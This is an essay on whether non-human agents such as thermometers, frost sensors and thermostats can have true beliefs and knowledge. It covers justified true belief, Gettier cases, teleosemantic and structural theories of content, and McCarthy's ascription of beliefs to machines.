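# Truth, belief and knowledge in non-human agents: correspondence with the world and Bayesian updating

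## The standard definition of knowledge, and a sensor to test it on

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it, and how it differs from opinion or a lucky guess. In *Knowledge, Concept of*, Michael Hannon counts "know" among the ten most common verbs in English and reports that it allegedly has an equivalent in every human language. People also say that a dog knows its owner is home, or that a phone knows where it is. It is harder to settle whether such remarks are ever literally true. For example, if a household thermometer reads 3 degrees and the air around it is at 3 degrees, we can ask whether the thermometer knows the temperature.

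Whether a thermometer knows the temperature depends on what knowledge requires. Someone might say no because thermometers have no minds, or yes because the reading is correct and not by accident. The same question arises for a thermostat, a robot or a language model, all of which have internal states that may or may not match the world. Philosophers developed their best-known definition of knowledge with people in mind, so this section sets out that definition first and then considers how much of it a machine could satisfy.

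### Knowing that and knowing how

The thermometer question is about a fact, that it is 3 degrees. Philosophers call knowledge of facts propositional knowledge, or knowledge-that. A proposition is what someone says or believes, as distinct from the words used to express it, so an English sentence and its German translation express the same proposition. Knowing a person or a city is a different kind of knowledge, called knowledge by acquaintance. Knowing how to swim or play the piano also seems to be different from knowing a fact.

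The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between knowing-that and knowing-how famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking the idea that skilled action always applies some known truth. He argued that if acting intelligently required first considering a proposition, nobody could ever begin, because considering a proposition can itself be done well or badly and so would require considering another one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Carl Ginet's reply that a person who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing uses the knowledge that the door opens that way, without putting any proposition into words. Ginet's reply seems right, and it leaves open the possibility that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Philosophers who think it is, called "intellectualists", hold roughly that to know how to swim is to know, of some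 way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The difficulty for this view is that a student can know such a proposition and still be unable to swim, for example after an instructor points to a swimmer and says "that is a way in which you could swim too".

Intellectualists usually answer that the student does not grasp the proposition in a practical way, but critics find this notion obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations that the system can already execute. On Pavese's proposal, representing a task practically means representing it in that form. The dispute is unresolved, and it affects what knowledge one can attribute to a machine. Someone who follows Ryle can say that a thermostat knows how to keep a room warm without granting that it knows any fact. An intellectualist who says this must also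 grant that the thermostat knows a fact. Another option is L. A. Paul's "instrumental knowledge", which consists in reliably and successfully using an instrument for a well-defined task. The question about the thermometer, however, concerns knowledge-that.

### Truth, belief and justification

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a belief or statement is true when it represents the world as it is, and a belief is false when no fact corresponds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes truth on this view as a relation to reality.

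A popular way to distinguish the two sides of that relation is to compare them to a map and its territory. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States, used this image in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a map scholar, transcribes both passages. A traveller going from west to east meets Paris, then Dresden, then Warsaw. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw has a different structure from the territory, and anyone who travels by it will waste effort or worse. "A map is not the territory it represents", Korzybski wrote, but a correct map has a similar structure to the territory, which is why it is useful.

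Later writers mostly kept the first half and dropped the second, the requirement of similar structure, which is more valuable for questions about knowledge. Mapping as Process traces the change to S. I. Hayakawa, whose popular version of 1939 left the requirement out altogether. It also fairly criticizes Korzybski for using "map" to mean a whole language in one line and a single statement in the next. We can define the terms more precisely for an agent. The map is the agent's internal representation, and the territory is the part of the world that the map represents. In the thermometer, the height of the liquid is the map and the temperature of the air is the territory. A height is not a temperature, but the liquid stands higher in warmer air, so the heights preserve the order of the temperatures, much as a good map preserves the order of the cities.

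Belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case, or regarding it as true. It needs no active reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out; people believe that they have heads without dwelling on it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses the link with action: to believe a claim is, typically, to be disposed to act as if it were true. In discussions of knowledge the word usually means outright belief, where the person has settled the question. A fan who thinks the home team will probably win does not yet believe, in this sense, that it will. (Degrees of confidence, which Bayes' rule revises as evidence comes in, are another way to describe the fan's state of mind.)

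Justification is the support that separates a well-founded belief from a guess. Most epistemologists require only that a belief have adequate support, not that the believer has ever argued for it. For example, people know that five plus five equals ten, though hardly anyone has tried to justify that belief or would know how to start. Epistemologists disagree about where the support must come from. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on states internal to the believer, such as the believer's evidence. Externalists also count outside facts, such as how often the process that produced the belief produces true beliefs.

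### Justified true belief

With those terms in place the traditional analysis of knowledge is short. A subject S knows a proposition P exactly when all three of these conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. S has justification for this belief.

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001; revised by Jonathan Ichikawa in January 2026) describes the wide acceptance of the "traditional" analysis among philosophers as something of a convenient fiction, and says that the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. The analysis remains the usual starting point because there is a reason for each of its conditions.

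Philosophers call knowledge factive, meaning that an agent can know something only if it is true. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, for example, because it isn't one. People sometimes use the word "know" more loosely. After the home team wins with a last-second comeback, they may say the crowd "knew" it would lose. Allan Hazlett has argued from such cases that the verb "know" is not factive, though he accepts that the state of knowledge requires truth. Most epistemologists interpret these uses as exaggeration. The truth condition does not require that anyone be able to check whether a claim is true. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

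The belief condition has had more serious opposition. Colin Radford (1966) imagined Albert, who takes a quiz on English history convinced that he remembers none of it. Albert thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets this and many other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that an answer given with so little confidence is not knowledge. Experiments by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that many ordinary speakers agree with Radford.

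The third condition is meant to exclude luck. A man who flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. But the condition does not exclude all luck. *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) recalls an example from Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948), in which someone who has every reason to trust a clock looks at it after it has stopped, at the one moment of the morning when its hands happen to be right. The belief about the time is true and, given the clock's good record, justified, but nobody would call it knowledge, since a glance five minutes later would have produced a false belief in the same way. Russell did not mention justification when he told the story. In *My Philosophical Development*, he concluded from it that "Knowledge consists of certain true beliefs, but not of all of them."

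Such examples go back at least to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who around 770 described a thirsty traveller walking towards a mirage and finding water under a rock at that spot. They are now called Gettier cases because Edmund Gettier (1963) used them to explicitly refute the three-part analysis in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In one case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, and deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without realising it, also has ten coins. The conclusion is true and Smith is justified in believing it, but Smith reached it by counting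 Jones's coins, and it is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket.

One natural repair is to add a fourth condition, that S did not infer the belief from anything false. This rules out Smith's case but not James's. James sits in a park looking at a robot dog that no one could tell from a real one by sight, and he believes that there is a dog in the field. His belief is true, because a real dog is out of view a few feet away, and he has arguably formed it just by looking, without inferring it from anything. Scott Sturgeon observed that any justification that does not guarantee the truth of a belief leaves room for a Gettier case. Philosophers have proposed many other repairs, but none has won wide acceptance.

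### How much of this assumes a human

Gettier's refutation concerns whether the three conditions are enough for knowledge, but it is also doubtful whether a machine can meet them at all. Gettier quotes two other wordings that were current at the time. Roderick Chisholm required that S "accepts" P and has "adequate evidence" for it, and A. J. Ayer required that S be sure of P and have "the right to be sure". Both wordings suggest that the intended knower is a person who has understood a sentence and could defend it if challenged.

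The analysis requires a proposition for S to get right, so even truth, which seems the least human of the conditions, is hard to apply to a thermometer. Whether it is 3 degrees outside doesn't depend on anyone's mind, but a column of liquid doesn't state a proposition by itself. The mark "3" beside it means 3 degrees because a manufacturer printed a scale for people to read. If the thermometer's state is to be true or false in its own right, and not merely useful to a reader, something other than that scale must give it content.

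Belief also requires a subject that takes the proposition to be true. If we fitted the thermometer with a loudspeaker that announced "three degrees", few people would think it accepted what it announced. Yet a friend who reads the same thermometer and says the same words counts as knowing the temperature. It is not easy to say what the friend has that the thermometer lacks, but it can't be a feeling of certainty if Radford is right about Albert.

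Whether a thermometer can meet the justification condition depends largely on how strictly one reads it. If justification means being able to give reasons, thermometers lack it, but so do infants, and so do most adults when it comes to simple arithmetic. If a belief needs only adequate support, animals are an awkward case. Fred Dretske wanted an account of knowledge that would let a frog, a rat, an ape or his own dog know things without "more sophisticated intellectual operations". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the analysis of knowledge grants that it seems odd to call a frog's beliefs justified or unjustified, though people attribute knowledge to animals all the time. Some philosophers drop the justification condition for at least one sense of "knowledge". John Hawthorne's example is a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital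 of Austria and simply counts the correct answers. If there is such a sense, a machine needs no justification to have that kind of knowledge, and the question is then whether it has beliefs.

### The frost sensor

A sensor that sometimes errs is a better test of the definition than a thermometer that is always right, which would be too easy a case. Suppose frost occurs on 10% of nights at a greenhouse. A sensor outside sounds an alarm on 95% of frosty nights and on 5% of frost-free nights. A controller wired to the sensor turns on a heater whenever the alarm sounds. The grower who owns the greenhouse can also hear the alarm.

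Both of the sensor's percentages matter. A siren that went off every night would go off on every frosty night, but its alarm would give no information about the weather. The 10% frost rate also matters, because it determines how many nights could produce a false alarm and how many could produce a missed frost. Bayes' rule combines all three figures into a probability of frost given an alarm.

When frost comes and the alarm sounds, there are three candidates for knowing that there is frost: the sensor, the controller and the grower. The sensor is in direct contact with the cold. Its state, alarm or silence, is about as simple as a map can be, and the sensor does nothing further with it. The controller has no contact with the air. It responds to a signal on a wire and would respond the same way if someone pressed the test button, but it acts as one would if there were frost, and the Open Encyclopedia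 of Cognitive Science treats such behaviour as typical of belief. The grower hears the alarm, comes to believe that there is frost, and can cite the sensor's record in support.

Only the grower fits the traditional analysis without stretching its terms, provided that an instrument with those error rates gives enough support. The grower is also open to Gettier's objection. If damp gets into the wiring and sets off the alarm on a night when there happens to be frost, the grower's belief is true and has the same support as before, but the frost played no part in producing it.

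Suppose the grower is away for the week. Frost comes, the alarm sounds in an empty greenhouse, the heater turns on and the seedlings survive. No person believes anything about that night's weather. If there is any knowledge of the frost, it belongs to the sensor, the controller, or the two together.

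## What makes a machine's internal state true or false

Nobody can know something false, so the sensor and controller in the empty greenhouse can know there is frost only if some state of theirs is true. But we usually call beliefs and statements true, and it is not obvious that a sensor has either. We can start with a device whose parts clearly have no beliefs.

### The pebble bucket

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes such a device in the dialogue *The Simple Truth*. A shepherd has to get every sheep into the fold by dark, because wolves kill any that stay outside. Searching the pastures takes hours, and when the shepherd gives up early, there is a dead sheep in the morning about a tenth of the time. So the shepherd nails a bucket beside the gate, drops in a pebble for each sheep that leaves, takes one out for each that returns, and goes to bed when the bucket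 is empty.

Suppose that at dawn all thirty sheep are in the fold and the bucket is empty, so the number of pebbles and the number of sheep outside are both zero. Each sheep that leaves raises both numbers by one, and each that returns lowers both by one. Because the numbers start equal and always change by the same amount, they stay equal. If all thirty sheep go out and twenty-eight come back, there are two pebbles in the bucket and two sheep in the pasture.

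The bucket can also be wrong. If one sheep slips out unseen, the bucket will be empty in the evening while that sheep is still outside, and the wolves will get it. If the bucket already has pebbles in it at dawn, a mistake the shepherd makes in the dialogue, it will still hold pebbles when every sheep is home, and the shepherd will search for hours and find nothing.

The bucket's pebble level can be right or wrong even if nobody believes in the method. The shepherd's apprentice thought it too ridiculous to work, followed instructions anyway, and came to believe in it only afterwards. A person doesn't strictly have to do the counting, either. The shepherd is tinkering with a flap of cloth on the gate, which a passing sheep pushes aside so that a pebble falls from a reservoir into the bucket. The flap is still unreliable and handles only the sheep going out, but one can imagine a matching device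 for the sheep coming in. The level would then be right or wrong even if the shepherd were ill in bed and didn't know how many sheep were out.

The influence runs one way, from the sheep to the pebbles. A visitor suggests throwing in extra pebbles to make extra sheep come home. The shepherd has already tried something similar, hiding dollar bills under a blanket and building a matching heap of paperclips, and adding another paperclip did not produce another bill.

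*The Useful Idea of Truth*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, extends the account to beliefs by way of a psychological test for young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under four typically say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is. Older children say that she will look in the basket, where she believes it is. Sally's belief is a pattern of activity in her brain and the marble is a small plastic ball, so either can change without the other. When a belief does match reality, a chain of causes has usually produced the match. Light bounces off an untied shoelace, enters the eye, changes the shape of a molecule in the retina and sets off nerve impulses, and the brain ends up in a different state from the one it would have been in if the lace were tied. (The same kind of dependence makes an observation count as evidence.)

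This shows fairly convincingly that a state can match the world even if no one understands or notices the match. Yudkowsky explains less well why the state is about one thing rather than another. When the visitor asks exactly when a pebble becomes "magic", the dialogue's joke word for representing a sheep, the shepherd gets confused. He resorts to saying that the purpose of the system is to keep track of sheep, but the bucket has that purpose only because the shepherd gave it one.

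### What Tarski's biconditionals do

The shepherd explains the bucket by analogy with the logician Alfred Tarski's sentence: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Likewise, an empty bucket is right if and only if the pastures are empty. Logicians call a claim of the form "A if and only if B" a biconditional, and every sentence that states something has one like Tarski's.

Tarski used these biconditionals to test proposed definitions of truth. A definition of truth for some language is adequate only if all the biconditionals for that language follow from it. People often say that the biconditionals were themselves his definition, as the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Truth, Semantics, and Meaning* does. His actual definition, which was for formal languages, began with a relation called satisfaction. An object satisfies the expression "x is white" if it is white, and Tarski built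 up the truth of whole sentences from the satisfaction of their parts. Defenders of many theories of truth hold that their theory passes the test, so the biconditionals do not by themselves favor the correspondence theory.

Whoever writes one of Tarski's biconditionals must also know already what the sentence mentioned on the left means, because the right side has to use a sentence with the same meaning. This requirement matters a great deal for machines. It is so easy to meet when both sides are in English that the biconditional looks trivial, but it is not trivial for a bucket. "An empty bucket is right if and only if the pastures are empty" is correct provided that an empty bucket means that the pastures are empty, and Tarski's test does not establish that it does.

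### The clock that is always eight minutes fast

Schwarz, in *Reliability*, considers a clock that consistently runs eight minutes fast. At noon its hands stand at 12:08. Anyone who reads it in the usual way will be wrong all day, but someone who knows about the fault can subtract eight minutes and be right every time. Schwarz says there is a good sense in which such a clock is reliable. Before we can ask whether an indicator is right, we need a mapping from its possible states to propositions. One mapping assigns to this position of the hands the claim that it is 12:08, and another assigns to the same position the claim that it is noon.

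For some devices, no mapping gives claims that are both accurate and useful. A stopped clock has only one state, so any mapping gives it only one claim, which will be either false for most of the day or too vague to be useful. But if a device's states vary regularly with the world, it will be accurate on some mapping and wrong on many others. To call a machine's state false, we therefore need a reason to prefer one of the mappings.

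*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the name "crude causal theory" to the view that a state represents whatever causes it: a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the cause of R is always the presence of an F. Jerry Fodor pointed out that this theory leaves no room for error. Suppose cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan is mistaken. On the crude theory, however, foxes are now among the causes of that type of belief, so the belief must mean "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Likewise, if damp in the wiring sets off the frost alarm on a mild night, the alarm would mean "frost or damp wiring" and would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Any account of what fixes the mapping has to solve it, because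 no one could learn anything from a state that could not be false.

### What could fix the mapping

For artifacts, the natural answer is that people set the standard by which a state counts as true or false. Feser (2010) recounts Fred Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings because of a malfunction. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because signaling this is the function we gave the doorbell. This makes error easy to explain, since the ring is false when it departs from the use we have agreed on.

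*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) shows how much can depend on the agreement. The coin tester in an American vending machine enters a physical state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. It sometimes also enters Q when someone inserts a worthless slug, which we call a mistake. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard machines couldn't distinguish the two coins. If the machine is moved to Panama, the tester is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

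People can have different conventions for the same device. An owner may set a clock eight minutes fast to avoid missing trains and subtract the eight minutes when reading it, while a guest assumes it shows the correct time. The same position of the hands is then true for the owner and false for the guest. Convention also can't explain how anything came to have a meaning, because people can only make an agreement if they already have thoughts that are about something. And it is of little use for the many internal states of a robot or a language model to which no engineer assigned a meaning.

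Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked for purposes in nature that could replace the designer's. Their theories, which philosophers call teleosemantic, start from the observation that a thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection favored such glands in the animal's ancestors for doing so. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so it misrepresents if it occurs when that thing is absent.

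Dretske also saw that it can be unclear what a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they have indicated it wrongly. But one could just as well say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. Dretske answered that a creature's states have a definite content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing. That seems too strict, since it appears to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

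Millikan's theory depends more on how other systems use a state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive because there was often danger when a splash came, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In general, a state's content is the condition that explains how responses to such states succeeded on the past occasions when they helped the responders survive. Danger only needs to have accompanied splashes often enough to make them worth heeding, and a splash without danger is false. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* treats monkeys' alarm calls in the same way. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, and each call is true when that behavior would help them survive.

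In the greenhouse, the controller uses the alarm to turn on the heater. This saves the seedlings when there is frost and wastes fuel otherwise, so the alarm means frost, and it is false when it goes off on a mild, damp night. The alarm's function comes from a designer, but Nicholas Shea's recent version of the theory accepts functions that come from design as well as from natural selection or individual learning. Learned functions would be the relevant ones for a trained machine whose states nobody labeled.

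Even so, teleosemantic theories disagree about what simple states mean. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on Millikan's view the frog's visual state means that there is food, because food made snapping worthwhile. Karen Neander holds that it means only that something small, dark and moving is there, since the frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value. So a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet is in error according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Similarly, if our sensor's metal casing falls below freezing while the air and the seedlings stay warm, a follower of Neander might well call the alarm true, while a follower of Millikan would call it false.

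Another objection to teleosemantic theories concerns the role of history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself created by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on most teleosemantic theories none of its states has a function and none is true or false, even though Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart. Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong, as it would have been wrong in 1700 to think that there could be water without H2O.

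Mendelovici (2012) raises the other objection in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. It could turn out that nothing is really colored and that our color experiences misrepresent objects in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan can hardly allow for this. For example, an animal's internal clock might always have been eight minutes fast, and its ancestors might have done well with theirs set the same way. When they succeeded, each state of the clock regularly corresponded to a particular actual time, so Millikan's method seems to make every state true. That may be right for the animal, but we have a reason to call a fast wall clock wrong, because its maker intended people to read its numerals.

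A different approach relies on structure, the feature of good maps that Korzybski stressed. Randy Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, drawing on an earlier book with Adam King, defines a representation as a "functioning homomorphism". A homomorphism is a mapping under which operations on things have parallel operations on symbols. If m is the mapping from situations to symbols, f is a change in the world and g is the corresponding change in the symbols, then

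m(f(x)) = g(m(x)).

For the bucket, x is the number of sheep outside, f is the departure of one more sheep, m(x) is a bucket with x pebbles, and g is the addition of a pebble. The equation holds because letting out a sheep and then looking up the matching bucket gives the same result as looking up the matching bucket first and then adding a pebble. "Functioning" means that the system uses this parallel to deal with the world.

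Gallistel's main example is the way animals find their way home. An animal's position is the sum of all its small movements since it left the nest, and its brain keeps a running total of them. The total must not shrink over time, or the brain would represent a stationary animal as getting closer to home. This would clearly be a misrepresentation, and the structural account explains why: the symbols would change without any change in the animal's position.

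But structure alone does not determine whether the fast clock is right or wrong. Adding eight minutes to every time of day leaves the order of events and the length of every interval unchanged, so the mapping on which the clock is right and the mapping on which it is wrong preserve structure equally well. A clock that sped up in warm rooms would be different, because it would not preserve the lengths of intervals. It is also unclear whether anyone could physically measure such a match without first choosing a mapping.

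Gallistel requires a causal connection between symbols and things as well as a shared structure. The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a course page, illustrates the full set of conditions with pencil marks on a wall that record a child's growth. The child's height determines where each mark goes, higher marks correspond to greater heights, and the parents use the marks to decide when to buy larger clothes. This is a better account of representation, but causes and uses now mostly determine which mapping is selected, so the earlier problems with them return. For example, in a computer that controls the temperature of a chemical bath, the number in memory depends on both the bath's temperature and the sensor's voltage, which have the same structure.

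Dennett himself argues that a state means whatever it means under the best overall interpretation of the system. Suppose the coin tester has just arrived in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then it identifies the first one correctly. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, but later ones will mean something once people notice that it is useful and start using it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what the state means. Interpretation can allow for error, because the machine makes more sense as a coin detector that occasionally makes mistakes than as an infallible detector of "coins or slugs". For very simple devices, though, two interpretations may be equally good.

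Fodor and John Searle would agree with most of this for vending machines, but they object when Dennett applies it to people. Suppose Jones travels to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and sees one through a window. Fodor and Searle think there must be a fact about whether Jones falsely believes that it is a horse or truly believes that it is a schmorse. Dennett thinks that here too there are only better and worse interpretations. If he is right, a machine's states can be true in much the same sense as a person's, whereas if Fodor and Searle are right, the coin tester has only the meaning we give it.

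This dispute matters little for the frost alarm, because an alarm on a mild, damp night is false under the grower's convention, the design function and the best interpretation alike. These accounts can give different results for systems whose states nobody assigned. For those systems, function seems the most promising of the four, because it explains error without assuming a reader. But *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports a conversation with three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's own view seems fairer: these theories left problems unsolved but made important progress.

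### Whether maps can only match other maps

So far we have assumed that there is a world for a state to match. A long-standing objection is that nobody can compare a belief with the world itself, only with other representations of it. If the grower doubts the sensor and walks outside to check, they are comparing the alarm with their own impression of the cold, which is also a representation. On this view, calling a belief true only expresses agreement with it, or claims a special status for one's own representation.

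In the dialogue, the visitor argues that whatever the shepherd says about reality is just another belief, so there are only beliefs. The shepherd answers that we can eat only with our mouths, so by the same reasoning there is no food, only mouths. His reply shows the flaw in the argument, which goes from a premise about how we check things to a conclusion about what exists. Yudkowsky adds that people's beliefs determine what they predict but not what happens. Since predictions and outcomes sometimes differ, we need a word for whatever determines the outcomes, and that word is "reality". An empty bucket is wrong if a sheep is still outside, whether or not anyone checks.

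The objection is right that no check is infallible, and agreement between maps can be worthless as evidence. The visitor owns several buckets that have always had the same level, and suggests that this agreement makes them right, but no sheep ever affected any of them. In the greenhouse, a second loudspeaker on the sensor's wire would always agree with the first, so their agreement would be no evidence that the reading was correct. A separate thermometer in the same air would be a real check.

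### Prediction, adequacy and deflation

Many who reject the correspondence theory do not reject its slogan that truth is agreement with reality. Butterfill, in *Awareness of Belief*, quotes the pragmatist William James as saying that pragmatists and their opponents both define truth this way and disagree only about what the definition means.

One proposal is that a claim is true to the extent that it leads an agent to predict its own experience correctly. An agent can apply this test using only its own experience, without an outside view of the world, which no agent has. The test also suits machines, since engineers can measure a machine's prediction errors. However, false theories can predict well. A shepherd who thought that removing pebbles summoned the sheep would predict an empty pasture at dusk as accurately as one who knew that the pebbles only counted them, as long as neither broke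 the routine. A defender of the proposal can reply that a further experiment would expose the mistake, and that truth is success in every possible test.

Yudkowsky gives an example that causes trouble even for this version. Suppose we send a photon into the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon will eventually be so far away that it could never return, even if it hit a mirror. After that, no observation could show whether it still exists or has vanished. Yet it seems true that it still exists. This suggests that predictive success is excellent evidence of truth but not the same thing as truth. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that there is any fact about the photon, but that is less plausible.

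Andrzej Bielecki (2020), in *The Systemic Concept of Contextual Truth*, replaces the truth of judgments with the adequacy of a model for an agent's goal. The agent, which can be a person, an animal or a robot, uses a model of its environment to plan an action and predicts the internal state it will be in if the action succeeds. After acting, it compares the predicted state with the actual one. If the difference is small enough, the model is adequate for that goal. A hungry fox, for example, expects to feel full after catching a rabbit. One failed hunt does not refute its model. Bielecki notes that only one cheetah attack in seven succeeds, and says that a predator should revise its model when it is in danger of starving.

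An unusual consequence is that a model can be too detailed. If one robot vehicle chases another at fifty kilometers per hour, ordinary mechanics is enough to plan the pursuit, and relativistic corrections only waste computing time. For spaceships at seven-tenths of the speed of light, the corrections are essential. Leaving out unneeded detail is sensible when designing a robot, but the extra computing time doesn't make a detailed model less true.

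Another weakness of the test is that it compares two states of the agent. Suppose the greenhouse controller's goal is for the alarm to stop. If a loose wire silences the alarm while the seedlings freeze, the controller ends up in the state it predicted, and its model passes. Bielecki accepts that there is also an objective truth about the environment, and that contextual truth is a kind of projection of it. The proposal therefore works better as an account of when a model is good enough than as a replacement for correspondence.

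Deflationists think all these accounts are too ambitious, because calling a claim true adds nothing to the claim itself. *The Useful Idea of Truth* illustrates this view before arguing against it. We can replace "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" with "Jane believes 'the sky is blue'; also, the sky is blue" without losing information. Similarly, an AI working in isolation could store a 98% probability that it is daytime, see a night sky after being shipped to another continent, and correct its memory, all without any concept of truth.

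Yudkowsky replies that the AI would need the concept of truth to state general rules, such as that nobody can make an accurate city map without going outside to inspect the streets. This is correct, but deflationists can accept it. They commonly say that we have the word "true" because it lets us generalize over claims that we can't list one by one. The argument shows that the word is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the word names a relation between maps and territories that needs a theory.

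Deflationism doesn't answer the harder question about machines, which is what their internal states mean. The deflationist's replacement works for Jane because we already know which claim she believes. Before calling the frost alarm false on a mild, damp night, a deflationist must explain why the alarm meant "frost" and not "frost or damp wiring".

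## When a machine's state counts as a belief

The frost alarm is false when it sounds on a mild, damp night, but a false alarm is not necessarily a false belief. A road sign can also be false, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, so the sensor or the controller can know that there is frost only if one of its states is a true belief.

### McCarthy's thermostat

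The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. His example turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too hot, the room is too cold, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs or goals to it, so it has no opinion about whether the heat is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because those words are part of our description of it.

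McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. In his view, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but only slightly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. One small benefit is that "it believes the room is too cold" applies to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

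A computer program whose complete listing we possess is a harder case. In principle we could predict everything it does by simulating it, without any mention of beliefs, but McCarthy gives six reasons for mentioning them anyway:

1. We usually can't observe the state of a running program directly, and what we do find out may be easiest to express as a belief.
2. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the program's surroundings to run one.
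3. Ascribing beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
4. The beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in belief.

For example, when McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve, but asking about their beliefs still helped him work out where to look.

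As McCarthy acknowledges, these reasons all concern the limits of what people can find out. They make a good case that ascribing beliefs is useful, but a useful description can still be a metaphor. Whether the ascription is also legitimate depends on what we convey about a person by saying that they believe the room is too cold. If that includes being able to explain the remark or feeling uncomfortable, ascribing the belief to a thermostat is not legitimate.

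McCarthy described a belief ascription as a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He thought it impossible to give a general formula for the beliefs of any machine, so he gave criteria for judging these predicates instead. Under a good predicate, the machine's beliefs change sensibly with new observations, include their own obvious consequences, and are as consistent as possible. The machine also behaves in ways it believes will achieve its goals. A good predicate ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to, so it ascribes none to stones. On this proposal, a machine in state s believes p if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good predicate B.

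McCarthy compares working out a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The frost controller does so little that it resembles a very short message. Under one predicate, it believes that there is frost and wants the seedlings to be warm. Under another, it believes that there is a signal on the wire and wants the heater to be on whenever there is one. Both predicates are consistent and economical, and both account for everything the controller does. Since they disagree, McCarthy's rule seems to imply that it has neither belief.

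### Searle's objection and the case for easy cases

In 1980 John Searle objected that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He considered this a counterexample to any theory that denies it. He said he was asserting this without argument, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it. His better point was that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from everything else, which it can't do if a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in exactly the sense that our children do. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and nothing in a thermostat corresponds to these differences.

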